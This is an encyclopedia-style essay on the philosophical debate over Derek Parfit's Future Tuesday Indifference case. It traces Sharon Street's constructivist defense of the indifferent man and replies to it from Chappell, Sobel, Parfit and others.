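# Sharon Street's Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference

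## Parfit's man who does not care about Tuesdays, 1984

Future Tuesday Indifference is an imaginary pattern of concern that the British philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A person who has it cares about all their future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit held that such a person is irrational, even if they know all the facts and think clearly. The American philosopher Sharon Street replied in 2009 that someone with strange but fully coherent values makes no mistake. The dispute is part of an old debate about practical rationality, the rationality of choice and action, over whether what a person ultimately wants can be irrational or only how they pursue it.

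Both sides argue in terms of normative reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favor of doing, wanting or believing something, whether or not it moves anyone. If a mushroom is poisonous, that is a normative reason not to eat it, even for someone who doesn't know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, almost all philosophers who write on the subject now distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons, the reasons people actually act on. A thing has final value for someone who values it for its own sake and not as a means. Most people value money as a means, but value freedom from pain for its own sake.

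Subjectivists about reasons think that all of an agent's reasons for action depend on the agent's own desires, aims or values. Objectivists think that facts about the objects of desire, such as what agony is like, give us reasons regardless of what we want. Parfit was an objectivist, and he designed the Tuesday case as an objection to subjectivism.

### The case and the charge

Parfit asks the reader to imagine a hedonist who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be. He cares equally about every part of it except Tuesdays. On a Tuesday, he cares as much as anyone would about what happens to him that day, but he never cares in advance about pain or pleasure on a Tuesday. If he must choose between a painful operation next Tuesday and a much less painful one next Wednesday, he chooses the Tuesday operation.

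Parfit spends most of the description stipulating what the man believes. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more. He agrees that the person on the operating table will be just as much himself. He does not think Tuesdays are special, since he knows that the calendar is a convention and the day's name is arbitrary. He has no other belief that might help to justify his attitude.

Without these stipulations the case would be easy to explain away. Parfit grants that people may be rational in choosing the worse of two pains if they want to do penance, toughen themselves or strengthen their will, or if they believe that greater suffering brings wisdom. They could all explain what the extra pain is for, but the Tuesday man could only answer that it will come on a Tuesday. "This is no reason," Parfit writes, and to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.

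Parfit uses "irrational" broadly, for any desire that is open to rational criticism, and desires can be more or less open to it. A wholly irrational desire, in his usage, does not directly give a person any reason to act on it. Parfit's charge is that the man's indifference gives him no good reason to book the worse operation, which could be true even if the man is not mad.

Parfit also doesn't consider tastes in sensation irrational. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and many people can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. If the man simply felt less on Tuesdays, there would be nothing to criticize. Parfit's criticism applies to how much someone minds the prospect of each experience when he already finds one more painful than another.

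### One year and one mile

Parfit compares the man with more familiar attitudes to answer the objection that nobody has ever been like this and that we cannot usefully judse someone so strange. Many people have what he calls the bias towards the near: they care more about what will happen soon, and will sometimes put off a pain even though this makes it worse. Parfit then imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because at half weight the three weeks count as only one and a half. Unlike the ordinary bias, in which concern declines gradually with distance, his concern drops abruptly after a year, and Parfit finds it hard to see how it could matter that much whether a pain comes 53 weeks from now or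 52.

Parfit gives a similar example about distance. A man with what Parfit calls Within-a-Mile-Altruism gives generously when a fire or flood strikes people less than a mile from his home, but does not help when the victims live a mile and a quarter away. His concern really does drop at one mile, and the limit is not a rule he adopted to keep his charity affordable.

Parfit calls both of these men irrational because their concern depends on a property which is "purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line." He is more lenient about similar attitudes that are more common. He sees nothing irrational in caring more about one's own community, and thinks that even a man with no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. He leaves open until a later chapter whether the bias towards the near is irrational.

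Calling the preference "purely positional" does little on its own to support that objection. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, points out that people often care about a pain because of something outside it. A parent who minds their own child's pain more than a stranger's hardly seems irrational, even though whose child it is has no bearing on how the pain feels. The objection therefore depends mainly on the claim that the preference is arbitrary. Philosophers have long made the same charge against the ordinary bias towards the near. Latham and colleagues, in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, trace it back at least to Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century. They use the Tuesday man as the model of a groundless preference, since extra concern for a time merely because it is close seems arbitrary in much the same way.

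### Hume, and faults of procedure

Parfit was arguing against a view whose most distinguished holder, he says, was the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume reasoned that a thing can be contrary to reason only if it can be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, represents nothing. Hume writes that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. A passion can therefore be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the judgment.

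Hume accepted that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does not offend against reason. He took the same view of someone who prefers what they themselves acknowledge to be their lesser good. This second case is very close to the Tuesday man, because the person acknowledges which good is greater and still wants the lesser one more.

Subjectivists need not be quite so permissive. On what Parfit calls the Instrumental Theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires. On the Deliberative Theory, he has most reason to do whatever would best achieve what he *would* want after ideal deliberation, with the relevant facts in view, a clear head and nothing distorting his judgment. A subjectivist can also demand consistency, and criticize someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples.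 These requirements are all procedural, because they concern how people form their desires, fit them together and pursue them. Procedural requirements also include instrumental rationality, which is skill and consistency in choosing means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. Substantive criticism, by contrast, finds fault with a final goal because of its content.

The Tuesday man seems to pass every procedural test of rationality. He has no false beliefs, and his preferences are not circular. His means suit his ends, since a man who wants to avoid pain on every day but Tuesday should book the Tuesday operation. He would learn nothing from ideal deliberation, because he already has the facts and thinks clearly. Anyone who still finds him irrational has to find the fault in what he cares about, and so has to accept that ends can be irrational as well as means.

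Parfit considers two ways a Deliberative Theorist might avoid this. The theorist could insist that nobody with such a preference is thinking clearly, but then he needs a list of irrational desires to define clear thinking, which concedes the point. Or he could predict that clear thinkers never have such preferences. Parfit finds this hard to predict and thinks it would not fully meet the objection even if true, because a complete theory of rationality ought to identify which desires are irrational, not just rely on nobody having them. His own proposal, the Critical Present-aim Theory, keeps the link between reasons and present desires but excludes desires that are irrational in themselves. He replies to Hume's argument that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, so a desire can fail to provide any reason to act even though it cannot be false.

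A defender of purely procedural standards might still object that the man's attitudes are inconsistent over time. On Tuesday he will care very much about the agony that he chose with indifference on Monday. As Chappell describes the case in *Parfit's Ethics*, the man knows that he will regret the choice and does not care about the regret either. Podgorski offers a variant without this inconsistency, in which a man named Garfield prefers pain on any other day to equal pain on a Monday, whether the Monday is past, present or future. Garfield would rather have an operation without anesthetic on a Tuesday than with anesthetic on a Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. His preference never changes, but Podgorski finds that it still seems defective. If it is, inconsistency over time cannot be all that is wrong with the Tuesday man's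 attitude.

A more promising complaint, associated with Michael Smith, is that the man fails to treat like cases alike. If pain is worth avoiding on other days, and feels no different on Tuesdays, then perhaps rationality requires him to regard Tuesday pain as worth avoiding too. Chappell observes that a subjectivist can accept this rule, because it governs combinations of desires and condemns no desire by itself. But the man could also satisfy it by ceasing to care about agony on *any* future day, which would make him perfectly consistent but, in Chappell's view, even more mistaken. Parfit later denied that a purely procedural view can call the man's preference arbitrary at all. In a passage quoted in *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010), he ties arbitrariness to the absence of any facts that give us a reason for the preference.

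### Whether a preference needs a reason

Podgorski's reconstruction of the argument starts from the principle that a rational agent's preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences, where a difference is arbitrary if it provides no reason to prefer one thing to another. According to the argument, the day on which a pain falls is such a difference, so a preference that responds to it is irrational. The principle allows people to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, because they normally like the taste of chocolate more, and that is a reason. Defining arbitrariness in terms of reasons makes it easier to see how a subjectivist can resist the argument.

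A Humean can reject the principle and say that final desires need no reasons. But a subjectivist could also accept it and claim that the man *has* a reason. If reasons come from desires, then his caring about the day makes it matter for him, so his preference is not arbitrary for him even if it looks arbitrary from outside. Podgorski admits that a desire that generates its own reason is somewhat odd. He also shows that this result follows from fairly familiar views, such as the view that a person's life goes better when their desires are satisfied, combined with the view that people have reason to care about their own good.

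So a subjectivist does not have to grant Parfit's "This is no reason." The sentence states what an objectivist believes, and someone who thinks that reasons depend on desires will want an argument for it. Still, most readers of the example find it hard to give up the verdict that the man is irrational. If his irrationality is more obvious than any theory of reasons, that counts against the theories that imply he is rational. Podgorski says that Parfit draws this lesson, but thinks a reader could also conclude that the case against such preferences is weaker than intuition suggests.

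A more modest defense allows that some desires are subject to reasons but holds that some preferences about time are still permissible. In 2011, Lowry and Peterson argued in *Pure Time Preference* that a pure time preference is not always irrational. They define it as a preference for something to come at one time rather than another "merely because of when it occurs in time" (quoted in Miller, Norton and Latham, *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*), and not because the benefit will be greater or more certain. An example is wanting to go to the opera tonight rather than next month when the two evenings would be equally good. Lowry and Peterson concede that the date is no reason for the preference. But it may be no reason against it either, and they think a preference based on such neutral grounds is permissible.

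Other grounds are not neutral. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, quotes their example of a person who prefers to eat at a cheap fish and chip shop because the food there is more likely to make them ill. Unless the person has a further reason, such as wanting an excuse to miss work, the risk is a reason *not* to prefer the shop. Greene thinks nearness in time is an irrational ground too, since someone who acts on it accepts a life that is worse by their own standards for the sake of an arbitrary distinction. In his view, the dispute is ultimately about whether we can ever criticize the content of preferences.

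The appeal to neutral grounds works best when the options are equally good. It could protect a milder Tuesday man, who must suffer a certain pain and would prefer to have it on a Tuesday. Parfit's man, however, chooses agony over mild pain, so his options differ in more than their dates. If the additional pain counts against the Tuesday operation in the way that food poisoning counts against the chip shop, a neutral fact about the calendar does not outweigh it. To defend him completely, someone would have to maintain that the additional pain gives him no reason at all because he does not care about it, and Street was willing to defend a man like that.

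## Street's theory of reasons and her 2009 defense of the indifferent man

Street published a general theory of reasons, *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), a year before she defended the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Guardo quotes its central definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. For X to be a reason for an agent A to do Y is for the judgment that it is one to withstand "scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons." An agent's practical standpoint is the whole set of their judgments about what is valuable and what there is reason to do. On this theory, only that standpoint and the ordinary non-normative facts determine what reasons the agent has. Philosophers call the theory constructivist because it treats reasons as a product of our valuing rather than something we discover. Guardo notes that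 it is also a form of subjectivism.

### How an agent can be mistaken

On Street's theory, people can be wrong about their reasons, because each judgment is tested against the agent's others. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) gives the example of someone who thinks that a stranger's membership in an "out-group" is a reason to treat the stranger worse. This judgment is mistaken if it would not survive in reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting their judgments until they fit one another and the facts. The person may hold the judgment sincerely even though other things they accept count against it.

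People can also be mistaken about their reasons because they don't know the facts. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout by the philosopher Selim Berker, reconstructs Street's example of a traveler who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and that a plane is the only way to get there. According to Street, the traveler cannot also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to board a plane. If she seemed to think so, she would not really be judging that she had to get to Rome. Street then extends the point to a traveler who doesn't know that a plane is the only way. This traveler also has a reason, by her own lights, to board one, even if she would deny it.

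Berker adds a case in which the agent's judgments conflict. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts. On Street's view, the deeper judgment takes priority, and depth depends on how strongly Beth holds the judgment and how close it is to the center of her web of judgments. If her judgment about living a long, healthy life is deeper, she is mistaken that she has conclusive reason to eat the chili.

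By these standards, an ordinary person who claimed not to care about pain on Tuesdays would very probably be mistaken, because most people have many other attitudes about pain that conflict with such an exception. Parfit's man already knows all the relevant facts. If he also has no deeper value that conflicts with his indifference, the theory implies that he has no reason to avoid the Tuesday operation.

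Berker doubts that Street can get this far merely by analyzing what valuing is. Suppose Ann judges that her neighbor has conclusive reason to go to Rome, and a plane is the only way. Ann's judgment implies that the neighbor has a reason to board one, but it doesn't follow that the neighbor really has that reason. To get from what an agent's judgments imply to what that agent has reason to do, Street needs the further premise that people's own values settle their own reasons. Berker considers this a substantive claim about reasons. Street denies that she relies on any such claim. She defends the rule about deeper judgments, for instance, by saying that we are asking about this agent's reasons, and that we should in an important sense identify an agent with her strongest and most central values. Berker replies that this needs support from intuition too. His objection seems right, and it matters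 here because the theory relies on the premise that values settle reasons to imply that the Tuesday man makes no mistake, and an objectivist like Parfit rejects that premise.

### The Humean version and the Kantian one

Street contrasts her view with that of Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian constructivist. On Street's account, both think reasons come from the agent's own standpoint, but they disagree about how much follows from simply having a standpoint. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, and through that to morality, whether or not they realize it. Street's view, Humean constructivism, is that an agent's reasons are whatever follows from that agent's values and the non-normative facts, and that no particular values follow from being an agent. Berker thinks Street misreads Korsgaard and that the two theories differ in other ways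 too.

A Kantian might hope to show that a man who is indifferent to his future Tuesdays commits himself to caring about them simply by caring about his Wednesdays. Street holds that any such commitment would have to follow from something this particular man values.

Street uses evolution to argue against realism, the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her premise is that natural selection has strongly shaped what humans value, mostly by shaping more basic tendencies that we share with other animals. If we had evolved to be more like social insects, for example, we might value our own survival only for its use to the community. A realist has to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths. If there is no relation, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer, and it would take an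 enormous coincidence for most of our values to be correct. Reflection cannot solve this problem, because we can only test some evaluative judgments against others that have the same history. The realist may answer that selection favored ancestors who could perceive evaluative truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because it is simpler to suppose that creatures who cared for their offspring left more of them, whether or not the offspring had any independent value. Constructivists avoid the problem because they hold that evaluative truth depends on what follows from our starting values, which evolution gave us.

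If this argument works, it counts against Parfit's objectivism but doesn't favor Street over Korsgaard, who also traces reasons to the agent's standpoint. It also explains why Street isn't troubled by the idea of rational creatures with very different values. A different evolutionary history could have produced them, and in her view they would be no further from the truth than we are.

### Two ways to fill in the example

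Street complains that Parfit underdescribes his example. Parfit carefully lists the man's beliefs but doesn't describe how the man lives through a Tuesday for which he has scheduled agony. According to Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two ways of completing the story.

In one version of the case, which fits Parfit's wording better, the man's preferences change at midnight. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then in conflict. The Monday self plots to make the Tuesday self suffer in order to spare the Wednesday self a smaller pain, and the Tuesday self tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if a new person took over the man's body every Tuesday, which raises the question of whether his other selves are wronging that person. A reader who thinks something has gone badly wrong may be reacting to the conflict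 or the cruelty rather than to the content of the Monday preference.

In the other version, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, including on Tuesdays. To illustrate how much difference this makes with invented numbers, suppose an operation would cause 10 units of pain on Tuesday or 2 on Wednesday. The clinic has booked it for Wednesday and charges a fee to change the date. The patient minds the fee as much as 1 unit of pain.

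On Monday, the man whose preferences shift gives Tuesday pain zero weight. He counts the Tuesday operation as 0 units of pain and the Wednesday operation as 2, so he pays the fee to move to Tuesday. After midnight, Tuesday pain regains its full weight, so he compares 10 units with 2 and pays a second fee to move back. He has then paid two fees to end up with his original appointment. If he foresees this on Monday, he might pay for a booking he can't cancel, and then his Tuesday self has to endure the 10 units.

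The man who gives every Tuesday zero weight counts the pain of a Tuesday operation as 0 and the pain of having it on the other date as 2, both on Monday and on Tuesday morning. He pays one fee, has the operation on Tuesday and doesn't regret it on Thursday. By his own reckoning, he has given up 1 unit to save 2. Nobody can profit by selling him one date and then the other, because he always ranks them the same way. The objection that he paid to turn 2 units of pain into 10 assumes that pain on a Tuesday counts.

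The wasted fees are a practical problem for the man whose preferences shift, but Street's theory does not obviously imply that he was mistaken on Monday. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, lists her among the subjectivists who think that only an agent's current desires give non-instrumental reasons. On that view, the man has no reason on Monday to avoid the Tuesday operation, but a strong reason on Tuesday. David Sobel, also a subjectivist, holds that if people will later have a reason to get something, they already have a reason to help bring it about. On Sobel's principle, the man should leave the Wednesday appointment unchanged on Monday. Shemmer replies that Sobel assumes what he needs to prove, that our future concerns give us reasons now. Someone who expects to lose all their intellectual interests and live for money, and who sees no attraction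 in such a life, does not obviously have to start working towards it today.

### Indy

Street uses the name Indy for the man who is always indifferent to Tuesday pain. As Chappell describes him, Indy goes through regular psychological cycles, perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history. During certain periods, which happen to coincide with Tuesdays, he feels detached from any pain. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the searing pain of hot coals. The detachment carries over to Indy's attitudes before and after, so on Monday he doesn't dread an operation scheduled for Tuesday, and he doesn't look back on it with horror.

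Street argues that Indy is no longer so obviously irrational once we imagine him vividly. He remains calm during the operation, and none of his later selves has a complaint. When readers first hear of him, they probably picture someone like themselves instead, in agony on the operating table and furious about the choice he made the day before. Indy knew what the sensation would be and how he would react to it, so anyone who still says he made an error has to explain what he overlooked.

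Indy is one of Street's "ideally coherent eccentrics," imagined agents whose values are bizarre or horrible but consistent with one another and with all the facts. Another is the grass-counter from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns, and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls thought that we would first look for another explanation, such as neurosis, but that if this really is the man's nature, a good life for him will center on counting grass. A third, the hand-clasper, comes from Philippa Foot, who doubted that anyone could intelligibly think it good to clasp one's hands three times in an hour unless a special background gave the act a point.

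The argument about Indy also applies to the grass-counter and the hand-clasper. A coherent grass-counter doesn't care about friendship or about what else he could do with his mathematics, and careful thought only confirms his interest in grass. If we imagine him as a neighbor who would admit, after thinking about these things, that he is wasting his life, we give him values that the example excludes. The hand-clasper would be making a mistake if he clasped his hands because he believed that it prevented earthquakes, but if he simply values doing it, he has no such belief to correct. We can find both lives pointless by our own standards, but on Street's view those standards don't give either man a reason to live differently. The same reasoning applies to a coherent Caligula who delights in torturing people, which is much harder to accept.

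### Chappell's forced choice

Chappell objects that Indy's case no longer tests the attitude Parfit described. If Indy feels detached every Tuesday, his Tuesday experiences may not be as bad as those on other days. His preference could be based on this difference in how the pain feels rather than on the date. Indy's detachment doesn't depend on knowing what day it is. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that he no longer minded pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He seems to have a fairly ordinary wish to have his pains when they won't make him suffer.

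Street's earlier work on pain lends this objection some support. In 2006, she proposed that a sensation is pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it to count in favor of avoiding, lessening or stopping it. She noted that some patients, after certain drugs or operations, report the same sensation as before but say it no longer bothers them. On her definition, the sensation is no longer a pain. If the same is true of Indy, he has no pain on Tuesdays to be indifferent to.

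Street also had an answer for anyone who identifies pain with the sensation alone. She imagined a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. The patient would not be wrong, she thought, to count losing the sensation as a small reason against letting the leg heal. Street can therefore defend Indy on either definition of pain. But both defenses depend on Indy not minding the sensation, and the man in Parfit's example will mind it.

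Chappell therefore proposes what he calls the pure version of the thought experiment. This agent's psychology is the same every day of the week, and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If he wrongly believed on a Tuesday that it was some other day, pain would feel as agonizing as ever. To make sure nothing but the date protects him, Chappell has him choose between two sessions in an experience machine, which can produce any experience in full. If he picks Tuesday, the machine will make him suffer intensely, if necessary by brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach. If he picks Wednesday, he will suffer only moderately.

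By definition, someone who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays picks Tuesday. Chappell then asks what Indy would do. If Indy picks Wednesday, he is sane, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. His detachment had only kept the question from coming up. If he picks Tuesday, then according to Chappell he only seemed reasonable.

A similar adjustment makes the grass-counter harder to accept. Rawls's man *enjoys* counting, so even a hedonist can see why it is good for him. To test whether valuing something is enough to give a person reasons, we need to imagine someone who finds counting grass tedious, gets nothing else from it, and still thinks he should spend his life doing it.

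### Whether the agent who picks Tuesday is mistaken

Street could reply that someone who picks the Tuesday session is alien to us but not mistaken. He knows what the machine will do, and his choice follows from his values. Chappell judges such a person to be as irrational as ever, but he relies on intuition and doesn't identify any false belief or inconsistency in the person's thinking.

The reply depends on the agent being coherent, which is less clear here than it was with Indy. If Street's definition of pain is right, the agent in the machine will react strongly against what he feels, even though he believes on reflection that Tuesday suffering doesn't matter. This conflict need not make him incoherent, since Street allows that people can step back from their unreflective tendencies and disavow them. But when an agent's judgments conflict, she gives priority to those he holds most strongly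 and centrally, and few attitudes are as strong as the wish for agony to stop. The agent escapes criticism only if his indifference is deeper than any concern with his own suffering that this wish reflects. If the concern is deeper, he is wrong by his own standards to pick Tuesday, and Street can agree with Parfit that he has made a mistake.

If we stipulate that it is, the intuition that he is mistaken remains. Street could try to explain it away with her evolutionary argument. Creatures who didn't mind injuries to their own bodies left few descendants, so we would probably find this agent mistaken whether or not he was. But that explanation will persuade only readers who already accept her case against realism. Her defense of Indy was less contentious, because readers could imagine his Tuesdays and see for themselves that little seemed wrong. Imagining the machine in more detail makes the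 agent's choice look worse.

Inside the machine on Tuesday, the agent is in agony, believes it is Wednesday, and judges that he has every reason to make the pain stop. On Street's theory, his reasons depend partly on facts he doesn't know, as they did for the traveler who had never heard about the plane. It is in fact Tuesday, and his deepest values give Tuesday pain no weight, so the theory has the uncomfortable implication that he is wrong to think his agony gives him a reason to end it.

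## Parfit's replies and the coherent torturer, 2011 to 2025

In the first two volumes of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit attacked subjectivism with an argument that does not depend on Future Tuesday Indifference. He imagines knowing that some future event will cause him agony, and having no desire to avoid it even after ideal deliberation. Subjective theories imply that he has no reason to want or try to avoid this agony. Parfit thought it obvious that everyone has such a reason, and concluded that the theories are false. According to Sobel's *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011), Parfit gives three arguments against subjectivism and calls only this one, the "Agony Argument", decisive.

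Subjectivists had long faced a similar complaint about morality, since on their view a person with no moral concerns may have no reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept this, but Sobel points out that it is much harder to accept that a person who doesn't care about avoiding agony may have no reason to avoid it.

Parfit anticipates two replies from subjectivists. The first is that the case is impossible, because a state isn't agony unless the person in it strongly wants it to stop. Parfit agrees about present agony, but answers that a person can know they will hate something next week and not care about it now. The second is that next week's desire already provides a reason today. Parfit answers that the theories he is discussing derive reasons only from present desires, or from what a person would now want after deliberating.

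Parfit's account of agony also bears on Indy, Street's man who feels detached from pain every Tuesday. Parfit thinks the state of having a sensation that one dislikes is bad. He doesn't think the painful sensation is bad in itself, or that anyone has a reason to dislike it. If Indy doesn't dislike what he feels on Tuesdays, he is not in agony by Parfit's account, and the Agony Argument gives him no reason to book the Wednesday operation. Parfit could therefore have agreed with Street about Indy and still objected to her view of a man who will hate the pain he feels on Tuesday.

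### Sobel's way out

Sobel accepts that we all have reason to avoid future agony, and argues that subjectivists can accept this too. They need only his Reasons Transfer Principle, the principle that future reasons create present ones. Someone who will be in agony next week will have a reason then to end it, so they have a reason today to prevent it.

Parfit might object that subjectivists can use the transfer principle only for agents who happen to care about their future concerns. Sobel replies that no subjectivist makes every principle depend on the agent's approval. Subjectivists say that desires give reasons even to a person who doesn't care whether they do. They can also require preferences to be transitive, which constrains what people may end up wanting. Like transitivity, the transfer principle doesn't tell anyone what to care about in the first place.

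Even if Parfit is right that only an objectivist can hold the principle, Sobel thinks subjectivists should "get over the loss of the label," since all reasons would still begin with concerns that nobody has a reason to have. He also thinks Parfit's definition of subjectivism is surprisingly narrow. Sobel takes the old dispute to be over whether our attitudes, including future ones, are the ultimate source of our reasons.

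Sobel shows that a subjectivist need not defend Future Tuesday Indifference, at least in a man who will mind the pain when it comes. But his defense doesn't help Street, because anyone who wants to defend the choice of Parfit's original man has to reject the principle.

In *Responses*, a set of replies to critics, Parfit told the philosopher Julia Markovits that people with weird desires were not his main concern. Nearly everyone wants to avoid agony, and he found it most implausible to claim that they have no *reason* to want this, even when they remember what it was like to be burnt or whipped. Markovits had suggested that coherence with a person's other desires can justify a desire, much as some philosophers think it can justify a belief. Parfit answered that beliefs conflict when they can't all be true, while desires conflict only when we can't fulfill them all. A person who wants to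 save one stranger's life and another's sight, and can't do both, has nothing to correct. Parfit also thought coherence was the wrong explanation. In his view, we have reason to avoid future agony because we would intensely dislike it, not because wanting to avoid it would make our desires more coherent.

Street has a better answer to this than Markovits does. As Guardo notes, she agrees that reasons are ordinary facts, such as the fact that a cookie is delicious. She can say that what agony is like gives nearly everyone a reason to avoid it. But on her view it counts as a reason for each of them because of what they value, so she can't say that it would be a reason for someone whose values gave it no weight. Her dispute with Parfit is therefore indeed about unusual agents.

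### Parfit on Hume

Parfit also replied to Julia Driver, who defends what she calls substantive Humean constructivism. Driver suggested that the badness of pain consists only in how we respond to it, and that there is something arbitrary about insisting that agony is bad if we can't explain why. Parfit answered that we should expect the most fundamental truths to have no further explanation. We may not be able to explain why two plus two could not equal five, he argued, but this casts no serious doubt on arithmetic. He conceded that he had not tried to discuss Driver's kind of constructivism in *On What Matters*, partly because he knew "too little" about it.

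Parfit then argued that Hume believed we have reasons to avoid future agony. Parfit thinks that when Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good, he was using "reason" for the abilities that lead us to true beliefs, and meant only that such a preference can't be false. Elsewhere Hume complains that people judge things more by comparison than by their "intrinsic worth and value." He also says that no quality in human nature causes "more fatal errors in our conduct" than the tendency to prefer a near but lesser good to a remote but greater one. Parfit concludes that Hume really believed we have strong reasons against such preferences, and misstated his view in the famous passage.

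The remark about intrinsic value fits Parfit's reading. But a Humean can explain the "fatal errors" without that reading, since people who keep choosing the nearer good often defeat their own plans and regret it. Hume was criticizing a weakness that most people would like to be rid of, so we can infer little from his criticism about what he would have said of a fully coherent man with no such regrets.

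### Caligula

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard posed a case that is harder for Street to defend, an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people. He knows exactly what his victims feel, and nothing else he cares about gives him a reason to stop. Street could make Indy seem reasonable by describing his calm on the operating table, but she can't describe Caligula's victims as calm. Guardo reports that Street nevertheless considers such a person entirely possible and holds that he would have conclusive reasons to torture others for fun.

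Street and Parfit discussed this implication in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), where Parfit devoted a chapter to her theory. Katzke quotes the main passages in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*. Street grants that some conceivable agents have reason to enslave a race, or to torture a child in front of its mother. She doesn't think this refutes constructivism, because "most real life human beings have no such reasons." Katzke adds that the rest of us presumably have reason to stop anyone who does.

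In Street's theory, a reason is always a reason *for* someone. Caligula's neighbors have excellent reasons, given what they value, to lock him up, so Street is not giving him permission to torture. But they can't truthfully tell him that he has made a mistake. The rarity of people like him doesn't answer Parfit's objection, which is about what would be true of Caligula if he existed.

In these passages, Parfit argues against Street's relativism and against the general theory behind her 2009 argument. He responds to an example from her 2008 paper but does not discuss Indy or her two ways of completing the Tuesday story. In a 2009 draft that Sobel quotes, he explained why Tuesday indifference is arbitrary, but he was answering Michael Smith. He does not address Street's 2009 argument directly in any of these exchanges.

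### Whether constructivism applies to itself

Parfit points out that Street's theory is itself a claim about what people have most reason to do, and asks whether it applies to itself. If it doesn't, it is true regardless of anyone's attitudes, and Street has accepted one truth of the kind realists believe in. Her evolutionary argument would threaten that truth as well. If she can defend that truth against her argument, realists can probably defend theirs in the same way.

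If the claim does apply to itself, it is true only for people whose attitudes imply it. Street accepts this, saying that a relativist had better be one "all the way down." Her worries about realism are about how we could know independent normative truths, and they would return if she allowed such truths at any level.

Street imagines Abe, a realist whose attitudes as a whole imply that realism is true. On her view, realism is then true for Abe. She admits that this is "clearly an unwelcome, unstable result," though not quite a contradiction.

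She tries to avoid the result by arguing that there could not be anyone like Abe. People's values differ, but she claims that every possible standpoint implies constructivism, because her evolutionary argument is sound from all of them. If so, a realist who reasons well from their own assumptions will give up realism.

Guardo argues that this conflicts with Street's constructivism about epistemic reasons, the considerations that count in favor of a proposition's being true. Her evolutionary argument relies on two assumptions about such reasons. One is that people should conclude that most of their value judgments are wrong if they accept premises that make this very probable. The other is that we should choose between scientific hypotheses by their simplicity, clarity and explanatory power. If epistemic reasons depend on a person's standpoint, someone could have a standpoint from which one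 of these assumptions is false. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually follows the evidence, but whose standards don't require her to accept conclusions that would make her severely depressed. Shannon is peculiar, but she still has beliefs, and the evolutionary argument doesn't work for her.

Katzke describes another person who might escape the argument, a realist named Gabe who thinks the moral truth is whatever gives an evolutionary advantage. He has no reason to worry that evolution led him away from the truth, so constructivism may imply that realism is true for him.

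Guardo doesn't think this defeats constructivism. Actual realists accept both assumptions, so Street can still argue with them on their own terms. He also offers a more ambitious answer, that constructivism doesn't apply to itself. The theory covers judgments about what a particular agent should do. The statement that all reasons are relative isn't a judgment of this kind, so it need not be relative. This would deal with the case of Abe, but it brings back the other half of Parfit's dilemma. Street regards constructivism as a substantive normative claim. If she is right, she needs to explain why this one normative truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

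### The charge of nihilism

Parfit had a more basic objection to the idea of truth for a person. We could say without contradiction that God's existence is true for theists and false for atheists, but "being true for theists isn't a way of being true." He adds that this would hold even if there were no atheists left. Katzke replies that if a value followed from the commitments of every possible agent, their agreement would not be an accident, and it might not even make sense to ask whether the value was true apart from agents. This is a reasonable defense of a Kantian like Korsgaard, but it doesn't help Street much, because she denies that any particular values follow from being an agent.

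Parfit argues that this leads to nihilism, the view that nobody has any reason to care about anything. If Caligula isn't missing any truth about what matters, then neither is anyone who opposes him, and Parfit says that "our deepest values would cease to be convictions."

Street had explained how values can be correct with a story about three simple creatures. The first values only its own survival and the second only its own death, and neither value is correct or mistaken. The third values both its own survival and that of its offspring. The offspring need it to feed them, so Street says it is correct, by the standard of its concern for them, to value its own survival. Parfit points out that this makes its survival valuable only as a means. He concludes that on Street's theory people can be mistaken about means but never about what has value in itself.

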